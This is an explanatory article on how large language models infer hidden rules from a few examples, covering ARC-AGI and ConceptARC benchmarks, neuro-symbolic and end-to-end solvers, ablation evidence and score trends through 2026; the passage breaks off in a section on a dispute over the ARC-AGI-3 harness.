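# Few-shot rule induction in large language models: why inferred rules miss some examples and break on new inputs

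## Few-shot rule induction and the ways it can fail

Few-shot rule induction means working out a hidden rule from a handful of worked examples and then applying it to a new input. Number puzzles require this, as does Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test format from the 1930s that uses patterns of shapes. The closest problem in computer science is program synthesis from examples, in which software searches for a program that turns each given input into its given output. Researchers now also use rule induction problems to test large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting text. A newly invented puzzle can't be in a model's training text, so a correct answer should come from reasoning rather than recall.

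In those tests since 2023, models have stated rules that fit some of the examples but contradict the rest. They have also handled one new input correctly and gotten the next one wrong, even though the same rule governs both.

### The task, with an example

Each worked example is a demonstration: an input together with its correct output. The new input, which arrives without an output, is the test input. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, write the goal down like this. Given k demonstrations (I_1, O_1) to (I_k, O_k), find a transformation T such that

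T(I_i) = O_i for every i from 1 to k,

and such that T also gives the right output on the unseen test input.

The rule must hold for every i, so a rule that reproduces only two of three demonstrations is false. A solver can detect this without help through a cross-example check, in which it runs its candidate rule on every demonstration and rejects the rule if any output is wrong. It can't do the same for the test input because it doesn't have the test output.

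Suppose a prompt contains three demonstrations: [4, 7, 2] goes to 7, [1, 9, 5] goes to 9, and [8, 3, 6] goes to 3. The rule "take the maximum" fits the first two but fails on the third, where it gives 8 instead of 3. "Take the second element" fits all three, but so do "take the middle element" and "take the second-to-last element", because these are the same element in a list of three. Checking the three positional rules against the demonstrations therefore can't distinguish them, but a longer list can. On the test input [5, 0, 6, 2, 9], they give 0, 6 and 2 respectively.

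### Why a few examples never fix the rule

Choosing better demonstrations or adding a fourth would not leave only one rule that fits. A five-element list would distinguish "second" from "middle", but other rules would remain. For example, the rule "answer 7 to [4, 7, 2], 9 to [1, 9, 5], 3 to [8, 3, 6], and 0 to everything else" is a well-defined function that passes the cross-example check, but it is useless. Replacing the 0 with any other number gives another rule that fits. Further demonstrations only lengthen the list of exceptions. Since the test input is not among the demonstrations, for any possible answer there is a fitting rule that produces it. This is usually called underdetermination.

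So a solver needs some way to choose among rules that fit the demonstrations, and the obvious criterion is simplicity. This rules out the lookup rule above, which is long and grows with every demonstration, while "take the middle element" stays the same length. Simplicity works less well for choosing between sensible rules, because how simple a rule is depends on the language it is written in. In Python, the second element of a list x is `x[1]` and the middle element is `x[len(x)//2]`, so choosing the shorter program gives "second". A person who looks at three numbers in a row may well say "the middle one", which fits the demonstrations equally well.

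Designers of such tests get around this by also assuming that the rule is one a human would find natural. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) introduced the best-known set of these puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and listed the knowledge a solver may presuppose. This includes objects that hold together and persist, goal-directed behaviour, counting and comparing small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. Psychologists call this Core Knowledge, and children have it very early. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a further assumption, the simplicity principle. It holds that a simple combination of those notions that fits the demonstrations is a better description than a complicated one. The two assumptions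 have to work together, because Chollet did not expect a solver to do well on the test inputs just by choosing the simplest program that fits the demonstrations. In the number lists, for example, `x[1]` is about as simple as a program gets, but it answers 0.

The "right output" in the formal definition therefore depends partly on convention between the designer and the solver. A model can reason without error and still give a wrong answer because it favors a different rule from the designer's.

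### Wrong rules and wrong applications

Suppose the designer of the number puzzle meant "take the middle element", so the right answer to [5, 0, 6, 2, 9] is 6. A model that infers "take the maximum" has a partial fit, meaning that its stated rule explains some demonstrations but contradicts at least one. A model that infers "take the second element" has an unintended rule, which fits every demonstration but isn't the one the designer meant. In a misapplication, the rule is correct but the model applies it wrongly to a particular input. For example, a model might state "take the middle element" and then answer 2, perhaps because it miscounted the elements.

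| Rule | Demonstrations it fits | Output on [6, 8, 1] | Output on [5, 0, 6, 2, 9] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the maximum | 2 of 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Take the second element | 3 of 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Take the last element but one | 3 of 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Take the middle element (intended) | 3 of 3 | 8 | 6 |

These failures need different remedies. Checking a rule against every example catches any partial fit, but not an unintended rule that fits them all. If the model misapplies a rule, the rule needs to be executed more carefully, which a computer can do if the rule is written as a program. The benchmarks make it harder than one would expect to tell which failure occurred.

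### How the grid puzzles work

In an ARC puzzle, the inputs and outputs are grids of coloured cells, from 1×1 to 30×30, with up to ten colours. Language models usually receive each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with 2×2 grids. A grid with one 1 and three 0s becomes four 1s, a single 4 becomes four 4s, and a single 6 becomes four 6s. The test input has a single 8, and the answer is four 8s.

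Even here, the unintended rule "fill the grid with the largest number" fits all three demonstrations and gets the test right. But the digits are arbitrary labels for colours. If the background were relabelled from 0 to 9, the picture would be the same, but this rule would fill the grid with the background colour.

The original puzzles had 3.3 demonstrations on average and, in most cases, one test input. The solver has to construct the whole output grid, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three tries per test input; the current rules, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, require exactly two predicted outputs, one of which must match. Solvers get a second attempt partly because the demonstrations can fit more than one rule. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, said when it launched the second version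 that some puzzles are explicitly ambiguous and take two guesses to resolve. A solver that couldn't choose between "second" and "middle" could submit both 0 and 6 and get full credit.

ARC-AGI now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is a later name for Chollet's corpus. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. Several rules may interact, one step may depend on the previous step's result, or the context may change how a rule applies. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive games and has no fixed set of demonstrations.

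ARC puzzles mix many ideas, which makes a wrong answer hard to interpret. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set of puzzles in the same format, grouped by concept. ConceptARC has 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle. Some later studies count each test input as a separate task, so the benchmark's reported size can be 160 tasks or 480. Puzzles within a concept vary a lot. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape in one puzzle, keep the lines that share an orientation in another, and copy both halves of a grid if they are identical in a third. People find the puzzles easy. With three guesses per test input, their average accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% depending on the concept.

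### What a single correct answer hides

Moskvichev and colleagues worried that getting a test input right in the original corpus doesn't show that a solver has the underlying concept. A solver could get a counting puzzle right with some other strategy that happened to work on that grid. The third column of the table above has the same problem. On [6, 8, 1] every rule gives 8, including the maximum, which a demonstration has already refuted. On a benchmark with only that test input, a partial fit, two unintended rules and the intended rule would all get full marks.

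This is a realistic case, since 68% of the puzzles in the human trials described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) had just one test input.

Wrong answers aren't much more informative. A model that answers 2 to [5, 0, 6, 2, 9] may have miscounted when looking for the middle element, or it may have correctly applied a different rule, "last but one".

Using more test inputs per puzzle shows more reliably whether a model has inferred the rule or is exploiting something incidental, such as the colours in a particular grid. For this reason, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test inputs each. They also checked every puzzle by hand for consistency and ambiguity, and corrected the 6.2% that had problems. Without such a check, some reasonable answers will be counted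 as failures.

But even ten test inputs show only the model's outputs. If a model gets some right and others wrong, it did not correctly apply a correct rule, but the error could be in the rule, its application, or both. For example, a model that consistently applies "take the second element" gets [6, 8, 1] right and [5, 0, 6, 2, 9] wrong. *BDH-CQ* (2026), a paper on a recurrent neural network that its developers tested on ConceptARC, treats mixed results on a puzzle's test inputs as evidence that the network does not apply its transformation consistently, since a correctly induced rule should transfer to all of them. If this means that the network misapplied its rule, mixed results are not enough to show it.

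The most direct remedy is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. Beger and colleagues did this with three 2025 reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). They sorted the stated rules by hand into correct-intended, correct-unintended and incorrect, where "incorrect" means the rule fails on the demonstrations. One of their puzzles closely resembles the number-list example. The input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. o3 stated this rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This odd rule fits the demonstrations and even produced the right output for the test.

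In another of their puzzles, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which fit only some of the demonstrations. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encodes each colour, and removed the first two. That rule fits every demonstration but gave a wrong test output because it relies on the arbitrary colour numbers, much as "fill with the largest number" does in the miniature puzzle.

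A model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues compared stated rules with output grids and found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, though agreement doesn't prove that the rule produced the output.

### Ways of producing an answer

Systems reach their answers in different ways, and the method affects which faults can occur. In end-to-end answering, the model reads the demonstrations and writes the answer itself, with no outside program checking or searching. ARC Prize runs its official tests on the grid puzzles this way. The model returns a grid without using tools or a harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it has.

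An end-to-end model can write a chain-of-thought, which is intermediate reasoning, before it answers. On the number lists, it might try the maximum as the rule, find that the 3 doesn't fit, and consider positions instead. A reasoning model is trained to produce long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Any cross-example check then happens in the model's own text, and the model can skip it or do it incorrectly.

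Test-time search doesn't rely on the model to check its own rule. A system generates many candidate rules or programs for one puzzle, tests them on the demonstrations, selects among them and revises them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* sketches such a solver, which writes programs in a purpose-built language, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood and submits the outputs of the best three. On the number lists, this kind of search would immediately reject `max(x)` but keep both `x[1]` and `x[len(x)//2]`.

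Test-time training updates the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a puzzle's demonstrations before the model answers. Three demonstrations are very little to train on, so developers usually add artificial variations of them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit this method with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize contests. The network can then answer by transduction, predicting the test output directly without stating a rule. Anyone who wants to know what it learned must then infer that from its outputs.

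### The competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why these failures occur. One explanation is that end-to-end models lack the structure rule induction needs, such as a separation between identifying the objects in a grid and reasoning about what happens to them. Another is that the models had too little training and computation, and that more of both has largely removed the problem. A third is that finding a rule and applying it are separate abilities, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

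Four questions bear on the choice between them: whether the rules that models state fit every demonstration, whether models apply an inferred rule correctly to new inputs, whether chain-of-thought improves rule induction, and whether test-time search or training closes the gap. The answers depend heavily on the date and the model. The strongest models of late 2026 score near the maximum on the grid puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best entry in that year's contest, which bars internet access during evaluation, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. But in November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still solved some test inputs of a puzzle and missed others.

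## The view that end-to-end models lack the structure rule induction needs

When a language model answers a grid puzzle end-to-end, one neural network reads rows of digits, picks out the objects, arrives at a rule and writes the output grid cell by cell. People who favor the architectural explanation think this arrangement is why models state rules that miss some demonstrations and break on new inputs. The network only has to produce likely next symbols and never has to write its rule in a form that anyone could run. A grid can look likely even when the rule behind it contradicts a demonstration. If a solver writes its rule as a program instead, a computer can check it against every demonstration and apply it without slips, though an unintended rule such as `x[1]` can still pass the check.

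Das and colleagues argue that end-to-end models "entangle perception and rule induction", and that this makes them brittle when a puzzle combines operations in a new way. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, write that language models miscount, lose track of rules over many steps and fail on slight variations of problems they can solve. They attribute some of these failures to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. If they are right, more training of the same design would not fully fix the failures.

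A common remedy is to sample many answers and submit the most frequent one. Suppose that seven of ten samples on the number puzzle follow "take the maximum" and three follow "take the middle element". The vote then gives 9 for [5, 0, 6, 2, 9], although the third demonstration refutes "take the maximum". Voting measures how often samples give the same answer, and many samples can easily make the same mistake. Voting cell by cell can even produce a grid that no sample contained. If three samples give a row as 110, 101 and 011, the majority in each cell is 1, so the vote gives 111, which may not follow from any rule.

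### From program search to hybrid solvers

This argument predates the language models it is now applied to. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC, and that the best approach was to treat it as program synthesis. The hard part would be designing the programming language, which needed Core Knowledge as built-in components that programs could combine. Chollet thought solving this subproblem was critical to progress in general AI, but called the paper's claims about what an ARC solver would imply "highly speculative".

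Searching for programs is difficult because there are so many of them. With n operations, there are n^d possible sequences of d steps. A language with 22 operations has 484 two-step rules and 10,648 three-step rules, not counting choices of colour or direction. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a small language for generating artificial grid puzzles. It has 129,600 programs with three stages and one extra setting, and 88.4 million when one or two further operations are allowed.

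Chollet's answer was to have a neural network guide the search, so that the solver tries promising programs first. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's contest, compares this approach with brute-force search, which dominated the 2020 contest. From 2023, researchers could make the search more efficient by having language models write candidate programs and an ordinary interpreter run them. But at the end of 2024, guided search was still not ahead of brute-force search, and both scored in the 40% range on ARC-AGI-1 with similar computing budgets.

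So combining the two had a good theoretical motivation, but in practice the result was a tie. Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic because neural networks generate the guesses, and explicit symbols and rules constrain them.

### How Das and colleagues divide the work

Das and colleagues, at the company CoreThink AI, built a solver that separates seeing the grid from finding the rule.

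Ordinary code first extracts the objects by treating the most frequent colour as the background and grouping the remaining cells that touch, including diagonally. It then records each object's position, size, shape, colours and enclosed holes. Relabelling the colours doesn't change the geometry, so this step avoids the arbitrary digits that the "fill the grid with the largest number" rule depends on. A language model (Claude Opus 4) adds a description where a shape or hole is ambiguous.

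Next, a second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compares the input and output objects in each demonstration and identifies which of 22 "unit patterns" could explain the change. These are larger operations than "rotate by 90 degrees". One fills the cavities in an object, another lets objects drop until they land on something, and another draws a bridge between two objects. Each pattern has parameters, such as the fill colour or the stopping condition. The researchers wrote the patterns by hand after studying 100 training puzzles. The system repeats this step five times per demonstration and passes on only the three patterns that o4-mini detects most often.

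Then comes the cross-example check, for which the system ideally turns each hypothesis into a program that it can run.

Finally, a third model, xAI's Grok-4, receives the demonstrations, the test input and a hint based on the surviving patterns, such as "fill every enclosed cavity of the blue object with yellow". It makes three to ten attempts at the whole grid, and the system decides each cell by majority vote. For very symmetrical puzzles, a rule-based solver does this step instead.

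The structural argument depends on checking hypotheses, but the working system often can't do this by running them, because many never become complete programs. Instead, it checks that such a hypothesis has the right format, refers to objects and colours that exist, is compatible with the observed changes and recurs across demonstrations. Recurrence is a weak substitute for execution. "Take the maximum" recurs in two of the three number demonstrations, which might be enough to keep it, but running it on the third would eliminate it.

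The solver is meant to show the value of enforcing a rule, but it enforces rather little. Nothing enforces the last step either, since Grok-4 writes the answer end-to-end and may not follow the hint. Das and colleagues list this among the system's failures.

### What the ablation supports

Das and colleagues tested which parts of the solver mattered by running it on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with the hints and the voting switched on and off, a method called ablation.

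| | Single answer | Voting over several answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hints | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Hints | 20.5% | 24.4% |

Hints added 5.5 points without voting and 6.9 with it, while voting added 2.5 points without hints and 3.9 with them. Hints also need less compute, because the system prepares them once per puzzle, while voting multiplies the compute for the final step by the number of samples. This is decent evidence that structured hints helped Grok-4 more than voting did on these puzzles.

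It is weaker evidence that the structure caused the improvement. The public set has 120 puzzles, so 5.5 points is six or seven puzzles, and the ablation gives only one score per configuration. Nguyen and Trinh reran a different solver on 120 hidden puzzles and found a standard deviation of 1.94 points between identical runs. The gain from hints is probably too large to be luck, but luck might explain the gain from voting alone.

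A more serious problem is that the hints bring in two other language models. Grok-4 works alone without hints, but the hints add repeated analysis by o4-mini and descriptions from Claude Opus 4. Grok-4 may have done better because the hints named objects and patterns, or because another capable model had already worked on the puzzle. Having o4-mini write a free-form hint at the same cost would help separate these explanations, but none of the four configurations does this.

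Das and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation isn't fully compute-matched. They point to a comparison with other language models at matched token budgets, where the best, GPT-5 Pro, scored 18.3%. That makes it less likely that extra computation explains the whole result. But it compares a team of three models with single models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the structure either.

One of the paper's counts is also hard to reconcile with the table. Das and colleagues report that their solver got 37 puzzles right on its own, 33 of them through the pattern-guided route. But 37 out of 120 is 30.8%, and the table gives 24.4%. Partial credit could explain the difference if some of the 37 puzzles had several test inputs and the solver got only some of them right.

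The solver reached 30.8% as part of an ensemble in which Grok-4 chose among four candidate grids, two from the solver and two from Jeremy Berman's system. Berman's system searches for rules written in English and scored 26.6% alone in the same test. The ensemble's gain shows that the two systems solve partly different puzzles. Any two solvers that fail on different puzzles can score higher together, so the gain isn't evidence that an ensemble needs a symbolic member.

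Das and colleagues also tried the method outside ARC, on KiVA, a test of visual analogies with pictures of everyday objects. A model sees an object before and after a change, such as a rotation. It must identify the kind of change, specify the change exactly and choose the picture that shows the same change in a new object. With a new set of hand-written patterns, the share of the 700 tasks with all three answers right rose from 30.7% to 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 35.1% to 42.0% for GPT-4o and from 76.0% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

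For Claude, almost all of the improvement came in the last step, choosing the right picture, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 57.0% with the hint. Claude identified the kind of change about 99% of the time with or without the hint, and the exact change 81% of the time without it and 82% with it. The hint therefore mainly helped Claude apply a rule it could usually already specify. This result fits poorly with the claim that end-to-end models can't induce rules, and better with the narrower claim that having a rule written down first helps them carry it out. Claude also used about 58% more tokens with the hint, so extra computation is again a possible explanation.

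### Solvers with more structure

Solvers that rely more heavily on structure should help show whether it matters. Joffe and Eliasmith built one that uses no language model. It represents each object as a long vector that encodes colour, centre and shape, using a vector symbolic algebra, which is a set of operations for combining vectors and taking them apart. "Binding" attaches a value to a slot, such as red to colour, and "bundling" adds several of these pairs into one vector. Undoing a binding recovers the value approximately, and comparing two vectors shows how similar two objects are. This gives the solver some of the flexibility of a neural network while keeping the parts of an object distinct.

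The solver first looks for the simplest set of actions that turns the input objects into the output objects in every demonstration. It then trains very small neural networks to predict when each action applies, as in "recolour the object if it is tall". To decide which properties are relevant, it holds out one demonstration at a time and tests whether a condition learned from the others predicts it. Finally, it applies the resulting program to the test input.

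Joffe and Eliasmith ran into a difficulty with separating perception from rule induction. In an ARC puzzle, an object is whatever group of cells the rule treats as a unit, so a solver can't be sure what the objects are until it has some idea of the rule. Their solver therefore ranks six definitions of an object and moves to the next if one doesn't lead to a solution. Das and colleagues' default procedure instead fixes the objects before any rule is proposed, and they name ambiguous object extraction as a source of failures. Perception and rule induction may not be fully separable in these puzzles.

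The vector-symbolic solver's hand-built structure helped on easy puzzles whose rules its designers had anticipated. It scored 83.1% on 1D-ARC, where each grid is a single row. It solved every puzzle that involved moving an object three cells, while GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, solved 24% of them. But its language has no operation for reflection, and it scored only 12% on puzzles that flip an object, while GPT-4 scored 70%.

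On ARC itself, the solver found programs that reproduced every demonstration in 48.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but it solved only 10.8% of the puzzles. Even if every correct answer came from a program that fit all the demonstrations, more than three quarters of such programs gave a wrong answer. On the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, it fit all the demonstrations in 11.7% and solved none. One likely reason for the gap is that the solver has an operation that can create any object from scratch, which lets a program reproduce the demonstrated outputs much as a lookup rule does.

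This is a real problem for the strong form of the structural argument, according to which the central defect is failing to satisfy every demonstration. This solver satisfies them all in nearly half the puzzles and still usually gets the answer wrong. The reliability of a check against the demonstrations depends on which rules are being checked. Passing is much stronger evidence that a program is right when a capable reasoning model wrote it. Nguyen and Trinh found that answers from such programs on ARC-AGI-2 were highly precise. The neural part of a hybrid saves time by narrowing the search, and it also provides information the check can't, about which rules a human designer would find natural.

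AlexNot, a 2026 solver, uses no neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as a test of how far symbolic methods can go alone. AlexNot searches for programs that compress a puzzle's demonstrations, trading off errors against complexity. The search is evolutionary, meaning it repeatedly varies its better candidates, and pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide it.

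AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to the 15.0% that Grok-4 got in Das and colleagues' baseline. It used only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. This suggests that explicit search contributes something. Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence for hybrid systems and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their main example is an ensemble that scored 31.53% on the 2025 ARC Prize leaderboard. It combines AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the contest.

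Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model repeatedly on hidden puzzles, and it averaged 28.96% on its own. The ensemble with AlexNot scored about 2.6 points higher. That is 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs, so a good run of NVARC alone could come close. It is plausible that adding AlexNot helped, since the two solvers work so differently, but one leaderboard score isn't enough to establish it.

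### The performance cliffs of early 2026

In March 2026, one could still argue that every approach faced the same limit. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and reported that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They attributed the drop to the number of steps in each rule, which they said averaged 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2.

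Parts of the survey by Vahdati and colleagues support the structural view. They say that systems with a "monolithic architecture", which have no separate perception and symbolic operations, score 20 to 40 points below hybrids. They also say that pure transduction reaches at most about 40%, although their own table of ARC-AGI-1 results includes a transductive system that scored 80%. But scores among systems that search for explicit rules ranged from 2% to 79.3%, and Vahdati and colleagues concluded that how well a team built its system mattered more than which approach it chose.

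The drop in performance on longer rules counts against the structural view, because neuro-symbolic systems fell as sharply as neural ones. If missing structure had caused the drop, the systems that had the structure should have fallen less. Vahdati and colleagues inferred a limitation common to all approaches. That inference also looks weaker now, and their own figures for the newest frontier models already showed the gap narrowing. The drops are best read as showing what systems could do up to early 2026.

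### Whether the claim survives high scores

By late 2026 the strongest end-to-end reasoning models had scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The structural claim is therefore false if it means that a single network can't infer rules from a few examples without external components.

Defenders of end-to-end models reply that long reasoning may let a model supply the missing structure itself. Chollet and colleagues suggest reading a chain-of-thought as a program in natural language, with more reasoning giving the model more room to explore and verify. They quote traces in which models appear to check a rule against several examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution "fails the complete set requirement" and that it will re-examine the arrangement. In another, the open-weight model QwQ 32B suggests that the output might repeat each input row three times, then compares this idea with the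 third output row. On this reading, the network still does everything, but it works in steps, so it can write down a guess and test it later.

This is a reasonable account of those traces, but it concedes much of the original view, because the check no longer requires a separate module or a symbolic language, only a model that has learned to reason in a certain way. A network could presumably learn to imitate a program search from written records of one, without running a program. "Architecture" in this sense means little more than a procedure, which training can teach.

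The reply also risks explaining every outcome, because any success can be put down to an internal check of the rule and any failure to missing structure. An example from Chollet and colleagues shows the difficulty, since Gemini 3 Pro solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. A written check of every demonstration is hard to fit into 96 tokens, so Gemini 3 Pro either checked its rule in a way that doesn't appear in the text or found the right rule without a full check.

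Another possibility is that the models are already familiar with this kind of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colours for those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't measure how much this helped. A model that has seen thousands of grid puzzles may have learned which rules designers tend to use, in which case its first guess would often be right even without checking.

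The high scores don't refute the claim that an outside program always checks a rule against the demonstrations, whereas a model reasoning in text may not. If this difference matters in practice, even strong end-to-end models should sometimes state rules that contradict a demonstration, and they should do so more often when they reason briefly.

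## The view that more training and computation have largely removed the failure

People who blame the failures on too little training can point to the progress made between 2024 and 2026. Developers trained models to reason and let them write far more before answering, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from single digits to above 95% in about a year and a half. Models answering ARC puzzles end-to-end still read rows of digits and wrote a grid, and ARC Prize's tests gave them no object extractor, purpose-built rule language or interpreter for candidate rules. This improvement should not have happened if a single network lacked something that rule induction requires.

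### The scores by date

The scores up to 2024 in the table below come from Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). The April 2025 figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, and the late 2025 figure is from Chollet and colleagues. The rest are from *Results*, ARC Prize's list of the scores it has verified. A dash means these sources give no score.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
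| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | — |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | — |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute | — |
| April 2025 | o3, high effort | — | at most 6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | — | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
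| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The April 2025 figure is the least reliable because o3, at high effort, returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles. It got 6% of those right, which is one puzzle. ARC Prize calls such partial results unrepresentative and at best an upper bound.

The first two rows are evidence that size alone was not enough, since language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but gained only five points. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that models without reasoning at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It credits the breakthrough to reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. So the defensible version of this view is that most of the failures were removed by training models to reason and giving them enough computation to do it, not by training them further to predict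 text.

The computation has also become cheap. On ARC Prize's benchmark, o3-preview scored 75.7% under a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In July 2026 a small DeepSeek model scored 89.0% on the same benchmark at two cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

The top scores leave little room to measure further improvement. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves about five of 120 puzzles unsolved. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored exactly 98.5%. They may all have failed the same one or two puzzles, and those puzzles may be ambiguous, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

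Testers can't confirm that nothing symbolic was added to the commercial models. ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a commercial model could be using its own behind the interface. This is less of a concern for the DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and anyone can run the network by itself. It scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, well short of the best score but far above any system's score in spring 2025.

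### How much models of the same season differ

Models tested later don't always score well. These are some of the smaller or cheaper models that ARC Prize tested in October and November 2026.

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% |
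| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% |

Nemotron does about as badly on ARC-AGI-2 as the models of early 2025 did, while GPT-6.2 does well enough that testing it alone would suggest the problem is solved. Whether language models seem able to do these puzzles therefore depends on the model.

Model size explains less of this improvement than one might expect. Thinking Machines' first Inkling model scored 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July. Inkling Small, which its name suggests is a smaller model, scored 40.1% two weeks later, and its successor, Inkling 2 Small, reached 81.7% in November. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters going by its name, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as o3-preview, which used an enormous amount of compute. Such models differ mostly in their training, but it isn't clear from the scores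 which part of the training mattered. It may have been practice on similar puzzles.

The reasoning budget matters too, and its effect is easier to isolate because the weights stay the same. ARC Prize ran DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at three effort levels. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at max. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the same increase in effort raised the score by only five points, from 84.0% to 89.0%. More reasoning didn't help on every puzzle, since the model solved several public puzzles at high effort that it missed at max. But even its low-effort score of 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 is so far above Nemotron's 1.9% that the reasoning budget is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two models.

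Vahdati and colleagues reported that scores fall twofold to threefold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. Qwen3.8-27B still falls that steeply, from 87.5% to 42.4%, but GPT-6.2 loses less than three points. Models seem to get past this drop as their training improves.

### Rules that a model has to discover by acting

The first two versions of ARC-AGI supply the demonstrations, but in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to produce its own. It sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours, chooses one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell, and then sees what changed. Each action yields a before-and-after pair, much like a demonstration, but the model chooses which pairs to collect. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning.

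This changes the consequences of a wrong rule. Suppose a model infers that a certain key slides a block until it hits a wall, when the key actually moves the block three cells. In a grid puzzle, the model could submit an answer based on this partly fitting rule and get no sign of the error. In a game, it will probably press the key in a wider space, where the block will stop before the wall and expose the error. However, every press counts against the model.

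It pays because the benchmark scores efficiency. For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score as

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a good human player (the upper median of those who finished the level). A cap limits the credit for beating the human. If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a model that matches the human on the first three levels and fails the last two scores 40%.

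A low score therefore doesn't always mean the model failed to find the rules. A model that completed every level but took twice as many actions as the human baseline would get 25%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

At launch in March 2026, no frontier model did better than 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

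### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score was misleadingly low. The official harness kept the model's past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

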